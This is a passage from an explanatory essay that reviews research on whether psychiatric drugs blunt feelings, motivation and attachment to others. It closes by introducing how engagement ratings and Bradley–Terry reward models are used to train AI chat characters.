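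This method has produced some of the best evidence against common dampening. In *Testing an mHealth Momentary Assessment Routine Outcome Monitoring Application*, van Os, Delespaul and colleagues (2014) followed 34 depressed patients who took imipramine, an older tricyclic antidepressant. Their watches beeped ten times a day for six days before treatment, and again six and eighteen weeks later. At each beep, they rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately on a seven-point scale. They also rated their current activity for enjoyment, skill, effort and challenge.

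The patients' response to rewarding activities had grown by 0.21 standardized units at week 6 and 0.40 at week 18. Their good feelings also carried over more strongly from one beep to the next. Their response to stressful activities shrank much less, by 0.07 at week 6 and 0.05 at week 18. Over the same period, average positive affect rose by 0.47 and negative affect fell by 0.26. None of the three simple changes in the table fits these results, because the gain for good events went up.

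Wichers and colleagues (2009) had earlier analyzed the same trial to see how patients who responded to treatment got better. According to van Os and colleagues' summary, these patients improved because they took more pleasure in good events, not because they became less sensitive to stress. If antidepressants worked mainly by dulling all feeling, we would expect less sensitivity to stress and less pleasure.

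These results have several limitations. Van Os and colleagues left out the placebo group to imitate ordinary care, so their figures combine the effect of imipramine with natural recovery. Only 23 of the 34 patients supplied usable data at week 6, and 17 at week 18, mostly because people grew tired of filling in paper forms. Imipramine is also not an SSRI, and antidepressants can differ in how they affect reward, as the reboxetine results showed.

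The measure can also understate blunting, because the score for how rewarding an activity was includes the patient's own rating of how much they enjoyed it. If a drug made a concert less enjoyable, the patient would score it lower, and part of the loss would show up as a less rewarding event instead of a weaker reaction. The gain could then stay the same, or even rise, in someone who no longer enjoyed concerts much. That probably didn't happen to most of these patients, whose positive affect rose substantially, but the method could miss it in a few.

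### Antipsychotics and pleasant feelings

People on antipsychotics, by contrast, lose pleasant feelings without losing unpleasant ones. In *Emotional Experience and Estimates of D2 Receptor Occupancy in Psychotic Patients*, Lataster, van Os and colleagues (2011) sampled the daily feelings of 109 people with psychotic disorders who were taking haloperidol, risperidone or olanzapine. These drugs block the D2 type of dopamine receptor. Haloperidol and risperidone bind to it more tightly than dopamine does, and olanzapine binds more loosely. The researchers used each patient's dose to estimate what share of the receptors the drug occupied.

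Among the 74 people on the two tight-binding drugs, the middle third by estimated receptor occupancy (68% to 81%) scored 0.64 points lower on positive affect than the lowest third, on a seven-point scale, and about the same on negative affect. The highest third (above 81%) scored 0.81 points lower on positive affect and 1.18 points higher on negative affect than the lowest third. There was no such link among people on olanzapine.

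Doctors may give higher doses to people who are more ill, so the illness could be responsible for the differences in mood. When Lataster and colleagues adjusted for symptom severity, the loss of positive affect in the highest third shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in negative affect shrank to 0.66 but remained significant, as did the loss of positive affect in the middle third. The researchers did not measure stiffness, restlessness and other movement problems, which become common at high occupancy and could themselves worsen mood. They also only estimated occupancy, which can vary widely between people on the same dose.

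To reduce the influence of illness on the results, Djordjevic, Gangadin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological side effects of antipsychotic medication after remission from first-episode psychosis*, studied 56 people whose first episode of psychosis was in remission, collecting 3,005 reports over eight days. People on drugs that block D2 receptors strongly (haloperidol, risperidone or amisulpride) reported 10 to 13 points less positive affect, on a scale from 1 to 100, than people on olanzapine, quetiapine or drugs that partly activate the receptor. A dose increase equivalent to 5 mg of olanzapine a day was associated with about 5.5 points less positive affect. Neither the type of drug nor the dose was linked to negative affect, although these participants had little of it to begin with.

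The same dose increase was also associated with a 7-point drop in how much people's feelings varied overall. This finding comes closest to common dampening. If events stay the same, halving both gains halves the swings in a person's feelings, whereas baseline lift only moves the swings up the scale. But a quieter life would also reduce the swings. Positive affect alone was also slightly less stable from moment to moment at higher doses, which doesn't fit a simple dampening of all feeling.

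Because each participant contributed only one period of data, the study can't show what would happen if the same person changed drug or dose. Djordjevic and colleagues cite a randomized experiment that supports a causal effect, in which 85 healthy volunteers reported more anhedonia on amisulpride than on placebo. They also cite six patients with schizophrenia whose pleasant and unpleasant feelings both faded after they switched to aripiprazole. Common dampening would produce this pattern, but in the larger study aripiprazole belonged to the group of drugs associated with more positive affect.

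### Drug, dose and person

Drugs that relieve distress therefore don't always dull good feelings too. SSRIs plausibly dull both in some people, but the antidepressants reboxetine and imipramine can reduce distress while leaving the response to reward intact or even strengthening it. Strong D2 blockers seem to reduce pleasure without reducing distress, at least once the psychosis has passed.

Differences between antidepressants are less certain than some reviews imply. Serretti (2025), in *Anhedonia*, judges SSRIs the least effective of the common antidepressants at restoring pleasure, with SNRIs slightly better, and considers agomelatine, bupropion and vortioxetine more promising. Many of the supporting studies are small or had no blinding. In one eight-week study of 60 outpatients, anhedonia improved more on agomelatine than on venlafaxine, but the patients knew which drug they were taking.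 A placebo-controlled trial of bupropion found a clearer improvement in anhedonia, but it had only 19 patients.

Bupropion's effects can also depend on who takes it and for how long. In another experiment that Serretti describes, 40 healthy volunteers took a single dose of bupropion or a placebo. After three hours, those on bupropion more readily saw ambiguous faces as happy and paid less attention to fearful ones, but the drug did not improve their response to reward, and there was a hint that they felt less pleasure. Depressed patients may still benefit from taking it for weeks.

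The order in which symptoms improve can also look like blunting. When 140 patients took sertraline for eight weeks, their anxiety eased in the first week, their depressed mood between the first and third weeks, and their anhedonia only after that. Three weeks into treatment, a patient would be far less distressed but would still enjoy very little, and could easily blame the drug for a lack of pleasure that began before treatment. This explanation becomes less convincing the longer the numbness lasts, and it can't account for people who felt pleasure before treatment and lost it afterwards.

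Most of the evidence on dose comes from antipsychotics. McCabe and colleagues tested only one dose of citalopram, and Durso and colleagues only one dose of acetaminophen, so neither experiment shows whether a smaller dose would have left the pleasant response intact. For SSRIs, the best evidence is still a handful of patients who recovered their feelings after lowering their dose, which suggests that dose matters for people the drugs affect badly.

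People also differ before they take any drug. In Djordjevic and colleagues' data, more than half of the variation in positive affect that drug and dose did not explain came from differences between people rather than changes within a person's day. *Moment-to-Moment Transfer of Positive Emotions in Daily Life* examined two groups of 43 and 50 depressed patients and found that those whose good feelings lasted longer from one survey prompt to the next were more likely to respond to treatment. A study of only patients who got better will therefore include many whose good feelings lasted longer from the start, and it may underestimate how often a drug dulls good feelings in other patients.

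## How might blunting reduce motivation?

How people feel about an outcome affects what they do next. Someone who comes home happy from choir practice has a reason to go again, and someone who feels awful after a quarrel has a reason to apologize. If a drug weakens such feelings, the singer may gradually stop going to choir without deciding to quit. Blunting could lead to apathy in this way, but people can lose motivation for other reasons too. They can still enjoy an experience (liking) but lose the drive to repeat it (wanting), so an outing that is as enjoyable as ever may seem like too much effort.

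### How outcomes shape later choices

Reinforcement learning models put this idea into numbers. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, used one to study the loss of pleasure in depression. In such a model, a person expects a certain value, *Q*, from each option. After trying an option and getting an outcome worth *r*, they adjust what they expect:

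new *Q* = *Q* + *α* × (*r* − *Q*)

The prediction error, *r* − *Q*, is what the person got minus what they expected. The learning rate, *α*, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of that error is added to the expectation. Suppose the singer expects 0.5 from choir practice and has a learning rate of 0.2. A perfect evening, worth 1, raises the expectation to 0.6. If the next evening is worth 0, the expectation falls to 0.48.

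A separate rule turns expectations into choices. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*τ* × (*Q*(A) − *Q*(B))))

where exp is the exponential function and *τ* is reinforcement sensitivity. Luo, Kanen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans*, describe this sensitivity as the extent to which people act on the values they have learned. At a sensitivity of 0, the person chooses at random. As it rises, they choose the better option more and more reliably.

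Suppose the singer has learned to expect a reward of 0.7 from going to choir and 0.3 from staying in. With a sensitivity of 8, an illustrative figure, the difference of 0.4 becomes 3.2, and the singer goes to choir about 96% of the time. With a sensitivity of 5.23, the same difference becomes 2.09, and they go about 89% of the time. The singer now stays home about one evening in nine instead of one in 25, even though they have learned just as well that choir is better.

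The effect would be small for someone with a strong preference. If going out had a value of 0.9 and staying in had a value of 0.1, the same fall in sensitivity would reduce attendance only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Someone who had learned to prefer staying in would go out more often. Lower sensitivity makes choices less consistent, so it reduces activity only in people who have learned to value activity more than inactivity.

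### Three weeks of escitalopram

The figure of 5.23 is 8 minus 2.77. Christelle Langley and her team reported the 2.77 reduction in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*. They gave 32 healthy volunteers 20 mg of escitalopram a day and 34 others a placebo, for at least 21 days. The groups had similar ages, IQs and proportions of women, and blood tests confirmed that the escitalopram group had taken the drug.

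The volunteers then repeatedly chose between two options. One led to good feedback more often, but partway through the task the options switched. Because the feedback was sometimes misleading, the volunteers had to judge each option by its record instead of its latest result. The researchers fitted a learning model to the volunteers' choices. The model included reinforcement sensitivity, separate learning rates for reward and punishment, and "stickiness", the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome.

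Reinforcement sensitivity was 2.77 lower on escitalopram, with a 90% interval from 0.40 to 5.29. The learning rates and stickiness did not differ between the groups. A reduction of 0.40 would mean the singer goes to choir about 95% of the time, and a reduction of 5.29 would mean about 75%, so the true effect could be almost unnoticeable or quite large. The more usual 95% interval would be wider.

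Standard scores on the task, such as the number of errors, did not differ significantly between the groups. The escitalopram group averaged about 9.2 errors and the placebo group about 6.7, but people varied so much that the gap could easily be chance. The model can detect a difference that these totals miss because it uses the order of choices and feedback. However, the result depends on whether the model describes people's choices correctly.

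A second task makes the finding more convincing. Volunteers made a first choice that usually led to a particular second stage, where they might receive a reward. People tend to repeat a first choice that ended in a reward, but this tendency was weaker on escitalopram (a coefficient of −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to −0.11). This estimate comes from a regression that did not rely on the learning model. In the raw averages, the gap appears mainly after rewards that followed an unusual second stage, when the placebo group repeated its first choice 88% of the time and the escitalopram group 81%. The same people did both tasks, so the second result supports the first but is not an independent replication.

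Escitalopram had no significant effect on attention, memory or the ability to stop an action, so general drowsiness is unlikely to explain the change in sensitivity to feedback. Some volunteers may have known what they were taking, since about 53% of the escitalopram group guessed that they were on the drug, compared with 16% of the placebo group. But that knowledge seems unlikely to have changed only their sensitivity to feedback.

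### Why the choices do not measure feelings

The link to blunting is plausible because weaker feelings about outcomes would produce this same pattern. Huys and colleagues put sensitivity in a different part of the model, where it multiplies the reward and represents how much the reward is worth to the person. If every outcome became worth about 35% less to the singer, the learned values of 0.7 and 0.3 would shrink to about 0.46 and 0.20. With sensitivity still at 8, the singer would go to choir 89% of the time, the same as if the values had not changed and sensitivity had fallen to 5.23.

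The two versions predict the same choices, so the choices can't show which is right. The volunteers may have felt less when they succeeded or failed, or they may have felt the same but let what they had learned guide them less. Luo and colleagues note that some researchers call low sensitivity "random exploration", because a person who is trying things out also picks the worse option more often. *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* found low sensitivity in patients with the disorder, whether or not they took medication, and interpreted it as more haphazard decision-making. Luo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which LSD, a drug better known for intensifying feelings, lowered sensitivity during the first part of a similar task.

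The model also uses a single sensitivity parameter for both reward and punishment. Langley's team took the result to mean that both had less control over behavior, which would fit common dampening. But a single parameter can't show whether both effects shrank equally, and the second task compared reward with no reward rather than with punishment.

Reward sensitivity also does not reliably track how much pleasure people report. Huys and colleagues combined 392 sessions of a task in which people earned small rewards for judging whether a cartoon mouth was long or short, and found that depression and anhedonia were linked more to lower reward sensitivity than to slower learning. But in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression*, depressed people with more anhedonia learned more slowly and were more sensitive to outcomes. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in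 a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports in its title that people with these traits performed no worse on a similar learning task.

The volunteers' own reports do not establish whether escitalopram blunted their emotions. Questionnaires on mood, anxiety and other traits showed no significant effect of the drug, except that people taking it had more difficulty reaching orgasm. Langley's team suggested that this might reflect reduced pleasure but acknowledged that the drug could cause it in other ways. The team inferred blunting from people's choices, not from ratings of how strongly they felt. Similarly, in McCabe's experiment, citalopram weakened the brain's response to chocolate but did not change how pleasant people rated it.

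### The brain-imaging follow-up

*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 64 volunteers who did a different learning task in a brain scanner. Both papers list the same trial registration, dates and site, and the 32 people on escitalopram have the same average age and IQ in each. The volunteers were therefore the same as in the earlier paper, with two fewer in the placebo group.

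In the scanner, the volunteers chose between abstract pictures in pairs. One pair could win them money, another could lose them money, and a third did neither. In the winning pair, one picture paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the losing pair had the same odds of a loss. Escitalopram did not affect accuracy or speed. But when money was at risk, people on the drug had a lower learning rate for punishment, by 0.15 (90% interval 0.01 to 0.31). After feedback on the winning pair, they also had a weaker response in the intraparietal sulcus, a brain area involved in uncertainty and in directing attention to valuable things. The researchers found no difference in areas more usually associated with reward, such as the nucleus accumbens.

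Langley and colleagues suggest that escitalopram makes the brain register the value of feedback less strongly, and that this could leave people both less sensitive to outcomes and slower to learn from them. The model partly supports this idea. After a few tries, a slow learner has learned only a small difference in value between two options, so their choices can look like those of someone with low sensitivity. Huys and colleagues pooled six datasets because slow learning and low sensitivity are so hard to separate.

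Even so, the two papers do not fit together well. The main finding in 2023 was lower reinforcement sensitivity on escitalopram, but in the scanner study the estimates were slightly higher on the drug for both wins and losses, with intervals that included zero. Learning from punishment, meanwhile, did not change in the 2023 task. The tasks differed in several ways, including whether the better option changed partway through, so the drug could have affected them differently. The mismatch could also be due to chance. The 90% interval for the punishment result only just excludes zero, and this was one of eight comparisons, so one result this strong would not be surprising even if the drug did nothing.

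If the 2025 result is real, it looks more like selective relief than general dampening, since people learned less from losses but no less from wins. *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition* reports that fenfluramine, which makes nerve cells release serotonin, also made people less sensitive to unpleasant outcomes. But in an experiment by Michely and colleagues, people learned more from punishment and less from reward after a week on an SSRI.

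Luo and colleagues offer some independent support for the 2023 result. They applied the same model to another 65 healthy people, about half of whom had taken a single 20 mg dose of escitalopram. Sensitivity was 1.68 lower on the drug, but even the 80% interval barely excluded zero. Sensitivity also fell in rats after 12 days of citalopram. But the rats learned faster from both reward and punishment, which would be unexpected if the drug had only weakened the effect of outcomes.

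The evidence from patients looks more like common dampening but is harder to interpret. *Exploring the effects of depression and treatment of depression in reinforcement learning* (Castro-Rodrigues and Oliveira-Maia, 2013) discusses a study by Herzallah and colleagues that compared untreated depressed patients, patients who had recovered on the SSRI paroxetine, and healthy people. The untreated patients learned poorly from reward, and those on paroxetine learned poorly from both reward and punishment. The treated and untreated patients were different people, and all the treated ones had recovered, so the difference could come from the drug, recovery, or the kind of patient who recovers.

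### When an SSRI makes effort easier

Motivation also includes working for rewards whose value is already clear, and an SSRI has had a different effect on this kind of work. In *A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost* (2016), Meyniel, Goodwin and colleagues gave healthy volunteers escitalopram or a placebo and tested them after about three days, two weeks and eight weeks. During each 30-second round, the volunteers could squeeze a handgrip or rest. A coin on the screen showed the rate of pay, and they earned money for as long as they squeezed above a target of 70%, 80% or 90% of their maximum force.

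Among the 58 people in the analysis, those on escitalopram earned an average of £35.90 per visit, compared with £30.10 for those on placebo. The escitalopram group held each squeeze for an average of 10.2 seconds, and the placebo group for 7.6 seconds. The drug did not make people stronger. According to the researchers' model, the burden of effort built up 31% more slowly on escitalopram, while the weight people gave to money did not change significantly. Higher pay also lengthened squeezes more on escitalopram than on placebo, which is hard to reconcile with general indifference to reward.

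These results can be consistent with lower reinforcement sensitivity. The handgrip volunteers could see what each round paid, so they had nothing to learn. Langley's volunteers had to learn which option was better, but choosing took only a button press. An SSRI might therefore help someone get through an immediate task but make their choices depend less on which activities had been rewarding in the past. No experiment appears to have tested both effects in the same people.

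The effect may also depend on how motivated a person already is. In *Role of serotonin in modulation of decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, patients were offered rewards in return for effort. Citalopram made motivated patients accept more offers, but it made apathetic patients accept fewer, especially when the reward was small. If this also happens in depression, a trial could find no average effect on motivation even though the drug helped some patients and made others more apathetic. The review *Neurochemical drivers of effort* concludes that serotonin's role in such choices is still unclear, and describes experiments in which SSRIs made rats work less.

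### Antipsychotics in healthy people

Studies in healthy people can test whether antipsychotics reduce motivation without having to separate the drugs' effects from those of schizophrenia. In *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025) gave healthy volunteers one week of amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, and one week of placebo, in random order. Clinicians who did not know which treatment each volunteer had taken then rated them for "negative symptoms", which include low motivation, reduced pleasure, little speech and a lack of emotional expression.

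Total negative symptom scores rose by 4.6 points on amisulpride compared with placebo (95% interval 0.9 to 8.3). The abstract describes this as impairment in motivation and pleasure as well as expression, but when these were scored separately, the changes in motivation and pleasure were not statistically significant. Volunteers spoke less and showed less emotion, but this doesn't show that they felt less. Amisulpride also made people physically stiff and slow, which could make a face look flat, and those who became stiffer had larger increases in negative symptoms.

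The brain scans are better evidence of an effect on reward. Amisulpride weakened the response of the caudate, part of the striatum, to winning money, and people whose response fell more tended to have a larger rise in negative symptoms. The fall was unrelated to their stiffness. In another group, aripiprazole, which partly activates the same receptors, caused similar movement problems but did not significantly affect negative symptoms or the response to winning. Movement problems alone therefore do not seem to explain amisulpride's effects, although the two drugs' effects on total negative symptoms did not differ significantly when Osugo and colleagues compared them directly.

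Haloperidol had a clearer effect on willingness to make an effort. *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making* (Erfanian Abdoust, Froböse and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 healthy people after a single 2 mg dose and, on another day, after a placebo. In each round, they chose between a small reward for a light squeeze of a handgrip and a larger reward for a harder squeeze, then had to do what they chose. They chose the harder option 74.3% of the time on haloperidol and 79.2% on placebo. On haloperidol, their choices also followed the values of the options less consistently, and their willingness to choose the harder option fell faster over the session.

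Haloperidol mainly reduced people's willingness to work for rewards, rather than their interest in rewards generally. The size of the reward influenced their choices about as much as it did on placebo, and in a separate task haloperidol made people more willing to wait for a larger sum. The drug also made people less alert, but the drop in alertness did not correlate with the changes in their choices. Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues accept that effects on movement could have contributed to the reluctance to work.

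*The effects of haloperidol on motor vigour and movement fusion* reports that rewards normally make people reach faster as they practice, but that this gain disappeared on haloperidol. The drug made no difference to speed among people who practiced without rewards, so it had not simply slowed everyone down. None of these haloperidol results shows that people enjoyed the rewards less. A drug can make people less willing to work for something they still value, so apathy on an antipsychotic is not enough to show that a person's feelings have become blunted.

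## Does blunting weaken attachment to other people?

Apathy can strain a relationship without weakening attachment, the bond that leads people to seek comfort from a particular person, look after them and feel their absence. Someone who finds it an effort to phone a friend may see less of the friend but miss them as much as ever. Blunting could weaken the bond directly, by dulling both the pleasure of someone's company and the pain of being apart.

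Christensen and colleagues surveyed 752 blunted patients, and 42% agreed that their antidepressant seemed to make them feel emotionally disconnected from the people around them. The figure was 45% among patients in the acute phase of depression and 40% among those in remission. If about half of all people on antidepressants are blunted, as broader surveys suggest, then roughly one in five people on antidepressants would report this disconnection.

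Christensen and colleagues found that emotional detachment from others was less marked than reduced positive emotion, with average ODQ scores of 15.4 and 20.4 out of 25. Detachment also differed less between the two phases of depression (16.3 and 14.8) than reduced positive emotion did (22.3 and 19.2). This fits the suggestion by the scale's developers that detachment is linked more to the drug than to the illness. But the people in the two phases were different, and friendships that weakened during a depression may take a long time to recover after it lifts.

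### How serotonin might affect love

The anthropologist Helen Fisher and the psychiatrist J. Anderson Thomson made the best-known case that SSRIs can weaken love. In *Lust, Romance, Attachment* (2007), they divide love into three brain systems. The sex drive depends mainly on testosterone, romantic love on dopamine, and long-term attachment on the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin.

Fisher had helped scan the brains of 17 young people who said they were "madly in love". When they looked at a photograph of their beloved instead of an acquaintance, activity rose in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to much of the brain, and in the caudate nucleus, which has many dopamine receptors. Experiments on prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, provide evidence that dopamine affects attachment. When researchers injected a dopamine blocker into a reward area of a female's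 brain, she stopped preferring her mate. When they injected a drug that imitates dopamine, she began to prefer whichever male was present. SSRIs raise serotonin, which can suppress dopamine, so Fisher and Thomson infer that the drugs could make it harder to fall in love or stay in love.

They also propose two other ways SSRIs could weaken attachment. People in love think obsessively about their beloved, and doctors use SSRIs to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the drugs might reduce these thoughts too. Orgasm releases oxytocin and vasopressin, so a drug that prevents orgasm might remove something that helps couples bond.

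Some of these steps are better supported than others. McCabe's finding that citalopram weakened the brain's response to chocolate makes it plausible that SSRIs weaken responses to other rewards, but the experiment didn't test responses to loved ones. The vole experiments blocked dopamine directly, which is closer to what an antipsychotic does. If the theory is right, drugs that strongly block dopamine D2 receptors should weaken attachment more than SSRIs do, but research on the question has focused on antidepressants.

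The evidence on obsessive thinking is shakier. Fisher and Thomson rely on a study in which people newly in love resembled patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder on a measure of serotonin function in the blood, though they accept that the blood may not reflect the brain. *Sex differences in romantic love* (Bode, Luoto and Kavanagh, 2025) describes a later study in which men in love had less serotonin in their blood than other men, but women in love had more than other women. If love can occur with either high or low serotonin, we can't assume that raising serotonin works against it.

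The theory doesn't clearly predict how antidepressants affect long-term attachment. Serotonin can suppress vasopressin, which should weaken attachment, but it can also stimulate the release of oxytocin, which should strengthen it. Men with high testosterone tend to have more affairs and divorces, so a drug that lowers the sex drive might help a couple stay together. Fisher and Thomson concede that antidepressants may strengthen attachment in some circumstances. Their argument is therefore mainly about passion and doesn't depend on whether long-term attachment rises or falls.

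### Losing desire and losing love

Fisher and Thomson illustrate the theory with patients. One, a 35-year-old married woman, took an SSRI for depression and anxiety, and nobody warned her about sexual side effects. When she lost her desire and ability to reach orgasm, she concluded that she no longer loved her husband. She planned to divorce him and kept this to herself for several years. After she switched to a drug with fewer sexual side effects, her desire returned. She stayed with him, and they had a child.

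Her story shows how much harm a doctor can do by not mentioning a side effect. It is less clear that her attachment had weakened, because she may have taken her loss of desire to mean that she was no longer in love. All five of the chapter's case studies involve sexual side effects, so the others have the same problem. A 26-year-old man stopped dating because he was embarrassed about impotence, so the drug disrupted his love life without necessarily changing his capacity for love.

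A letter from a Texas doctor, Jerry Frankel, describes something closer to blunting. After two bouts of depression, he was taking antidepressants indefinitely when "blandness" replaced his enthusiasm for life and his romantic feelings for his wife declined sharply. He gradually stopped the medication with his therapist's approval, and his enthusiasm and romantic feelings returned. The timing suggests that the medication was responsible, but he knew he was stopping it and presumably hoped to feel more, which may have contributed to the change. Fisher told Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?* that she had received a lot of similar mail, though people whose marriages were unaffected had little reason to write to her.

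### Couples on SSRIs and tricyclics

*Dimorphic changes of some features of loving relationships* (Marazziti, Akiskal and colleagues, 2014) went beyond single cases by comparing two kinds of antidepressant, SSRIs and the older tricyclics. The study recruited 192 outpatients with mild or moderate depression, 123 women and 69 men. All were in a loving relationship and had taken a single antidepressant of one of these kinds for at least six months. They filled in a questionnaire called "Sex, Attachment, Love" (SALT), which the researchers had designed for the study.

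SSRIs affected feelings of love and attachment toward the partner, especially in men. Among patients on tricyclics, women complained of more sexual side effects than men. In the questionnaire's "Love" and "Sex" domains, the differences between the drugs also depended on whether the patient was a man or a woman.

Live Science's *Antidepressants Affect Feelings of Love for Partner* describes some of the answers patients gave when they compared their feelings before and after starting the drug. Those on SSRIs were more likely than those on tricyclics to say they had become less comfortable sharing their partner's thoughts and feelings, and less eager for their love to last forever. Men on SSRIs were less likely than women on SSRIs to ask their partner for help or to take care of them. These answers are about closeness and care, so sexual side effects don't obviously explain them.

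The tricyclic group makes this study more informative than a survey of SSRI users alone. Passion usually fades as a relationship ages, which should often lead people in both groups to remember stronger feelings from its early days. But doctors chose the drugs, and they may have given SSRIs to different kinds of patient. People also answered from memory about a time when they may have had untreated depression, and without a placebo group we can't tell how much either type of drug changed their feelings.

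The sex difference is hard to interpret. There were only 69 men, divided between two kinds of drug, so a few unhappy relationships could have noticeably changed the result. But men also had higher blunting scores than women in Christensen's survey (93.5 against 86.8), so men on antidepressants may lose more feeling, or report it differently.

But an earlier survey, *The Relationship Between Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Romantic Relationship Quality* (Phillips Meyer, 2008), found no significant difference in relationship quality between people who took an SSRI and those who did not. It covered 165 people who had been with their partner for at least two years. The analysis adjusted for ten other factors, including interest in sex, sexual satisfaction and time spent with the partner. If an SSRI damages a relationship by reducing desire or making people withdraw, adjusting for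 desire and time together would hide the damage.

Phillips Meyer also asked whether participants' partners took an antidepressant. Those whose partners took one were less satisfied with their sexual relationship, though the groups did not differ significantly in overall satisfaction. The partner's depression could easily explain the lower sexual satisfaction.

### Young adults in love

The main evidence against Fisher and Thomson comes from Bode, Kowal and colleagues (2025), in *SSRI use is not associated with the intensity of romantic love*. They analyzed data on 810 young adults from an international survey of people in love. Women and people with mental health problems were more likely to take an SSRI, but SSRI use was not associated with the intensity of love, obsessive thinking about the loved one, commitment or how often the couple had sex.

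Dolan (2025), in *Popular antidepressants don’t appear to dull romantic love, study finds*, reports that only 76 of the 810 participants took an SSRI, though that is probably enough to reveal a moderate effect. The researchers measured the intensity of love with the Passionate Love Scale, which has 30 statements, each scored from 1 to 9. In a nearly identical sample from the same survey, scores averaged about 210 with a standard deviation of about 31, so a simple comparison of 76 users with 734 others would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 or 11 points. If SSRIs greatly reduced passion in everyone who took them, the difference should have shown up.

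The more serious problem is that the survey only admitted people who were already in love, had been for no more than 23 months, and scored at least about 130 on the scale. Suppose 100 people take an SSRI, and it ends love in 20 of them and doesn't affect the other 80. The survey would include only the 80, who would love as intensely as anyone else, and the drug would look harmless. The sample also excludes people who never fell in love but might have without the drug. According to the Washington Examiner's *What have antidepressants done to Gen Z’s interest in relationships?*, some people who took SSRIs in their teens say they no longer have crushes. Such accounts don't show that the drugs were responsible, but these people could not have entered the study.

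Bode acknowledged to Dolan that the sample would have missed anyone who fell out of love on an SSRI. One way to check for this effect would be to compare the rate of SSRI use among people in love with the rate among similar people who are not. If the drugs often end or prevent love, the rate should be lower among people in love. A survey restricted to people in love doesn't allow that comparison.

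The finding on sex may be a sign of this problem. SSRIs often cause sexual difficulties, yet users had sex as often as other participants, which surprised Bode. Couples may keep having sex despite these difficulties. But George Dawson notes in *Romantic Love and SSRIs* (2025) that the study's entry rules may have excluded people with sexual side effects.

Bode and colleagues did not ask about dose or how long people had taken the drug, so their study can't separate people who began an SSRI three years before meeting their partner from people who began the week before the study. Only the first group is good evidence that the drug doesn't stop people from falling in love. The study also covers only new love, and a drug could leave the excitement of the first year intact but still weaken the bond between people who have lived together for twenty years.

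### Sharing other people's joy

In the most rigorous experiment on feelings about other people, acetaminophen reduced students' pleasure in others' good news. Mischkowski and colleagues gave 59 students 1,000 mg of the drug and 55 a placebo. An hour later, the students read four short stories about people's good fortune. In one, a man proposes to his girlfriend on a hike and she accepts. In another, a father keeps his promise to attend his daughter's concert and tells her how proud he is.

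The students on acetaminophen felt less "joyful" and "uplifted" themselves, and they also had weaker feelings, such as warmth and tenderness, toward the people in the stories. The drug accounted for about 10% of the variation in each kind of feeling. It did not significantly change the students' estimates of how much pleasure those people felt or their judgments of the events. They apparently understood the good news about as well as students not on the drug but shared less of the pleasure, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest change in understanding.

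About 62% of the students guessed correctly which treatment they had received, but the results held after the researchers adjusted for these guesses. Mischkowski's team had already found in the same experiment that acetaminophen reduced empathy for other people's pain. Both results seem to reflect the same dampening of feelings about others.

This suggests one way blunting could weaken a relationship. People grow closer when they respond warmly to each other's good news, and a partner may notice when congratulations have the right words but little feeling. However, the students had taken a single dose of a drug that is not an antidepressant, and they were reading about fictional strangers. Being less moved by a fictional engagement is very different from loving one's husband less, and people can remain devoted to someone whose successes no longer excite them.

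### A trial that could settle the question

The claim that blunting weakens attachment to other people has the weakest evidence of the clinical claims about it. Placebo-controlled experiments have shown that some drugs change people's response to reward or their willingness to make an effort. No such trial appears to have measured how people feel about a partner or close friend over months of taking an SSRI.

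Fisher told Scientific American that the ideal study would give SSRIs to happy, healthy people in good relationships, but she doubted that many would volunteer or that it would be ethical to put their relationships at risk. Healthy volunteers have since taken escitalopram for up to eight weeks in experiments on motivation, so such a study is not impossible. It would be more practical to recruit couples in which one partner has recovered on an SSRI and is considering stopping. Researchers could randomly assign these patients either to continue or to change gradually to a placebo, without either partner knowing which. Both partners would rate their closeness before the change and for at least six months afterwards, and the researchers would keep following people who separated. They would measure sexual function, depression and blunting separately, and record how the patient responded to the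 partner's good and bad days. They would need about 175 couples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

If SSRIs weaken attachment by blunting feeling, patients who stop taking them should become closer to their partners as their emotions return, even if they never had sexual side effects. If closeness improves only in couples whose sex lives recover, blunting is probably not the cause. Researchers running a trial to test this would need to taper the drug slowly and follow couples well beyond the first few weeks, because some patients would relapse into depression or have withdrawal symptoms, which could damage a relationship and hide any benefit of stopping. In a second trial, of people starting treatment, researchers could include single patients and record whether they become attracted to anyone new.

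## What do satisfaction and sentiment signals teach an assistant?

A couple in such a trial would rate their closeness for at least six months. The ratings used to train an assistant usually come within minutes of a reply, before it could have had much effect on anyone's life. The third of the four claims is that training on these signals favours replies that dull feeling. Whether this is true depends on what developers measure and when.

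### From comparisons to a score

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators read a conversation with two possible next replies and choose the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*, and uses the difference between the scores to predict the choice:

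*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It has the same form as the rule that turned the singer's expectations into choices, with the sensitivity set to 1. If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty of −log *P*, where *P* is the predicted chance of the choice the annotator made. The penalty here is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so surprising choices change the model more.

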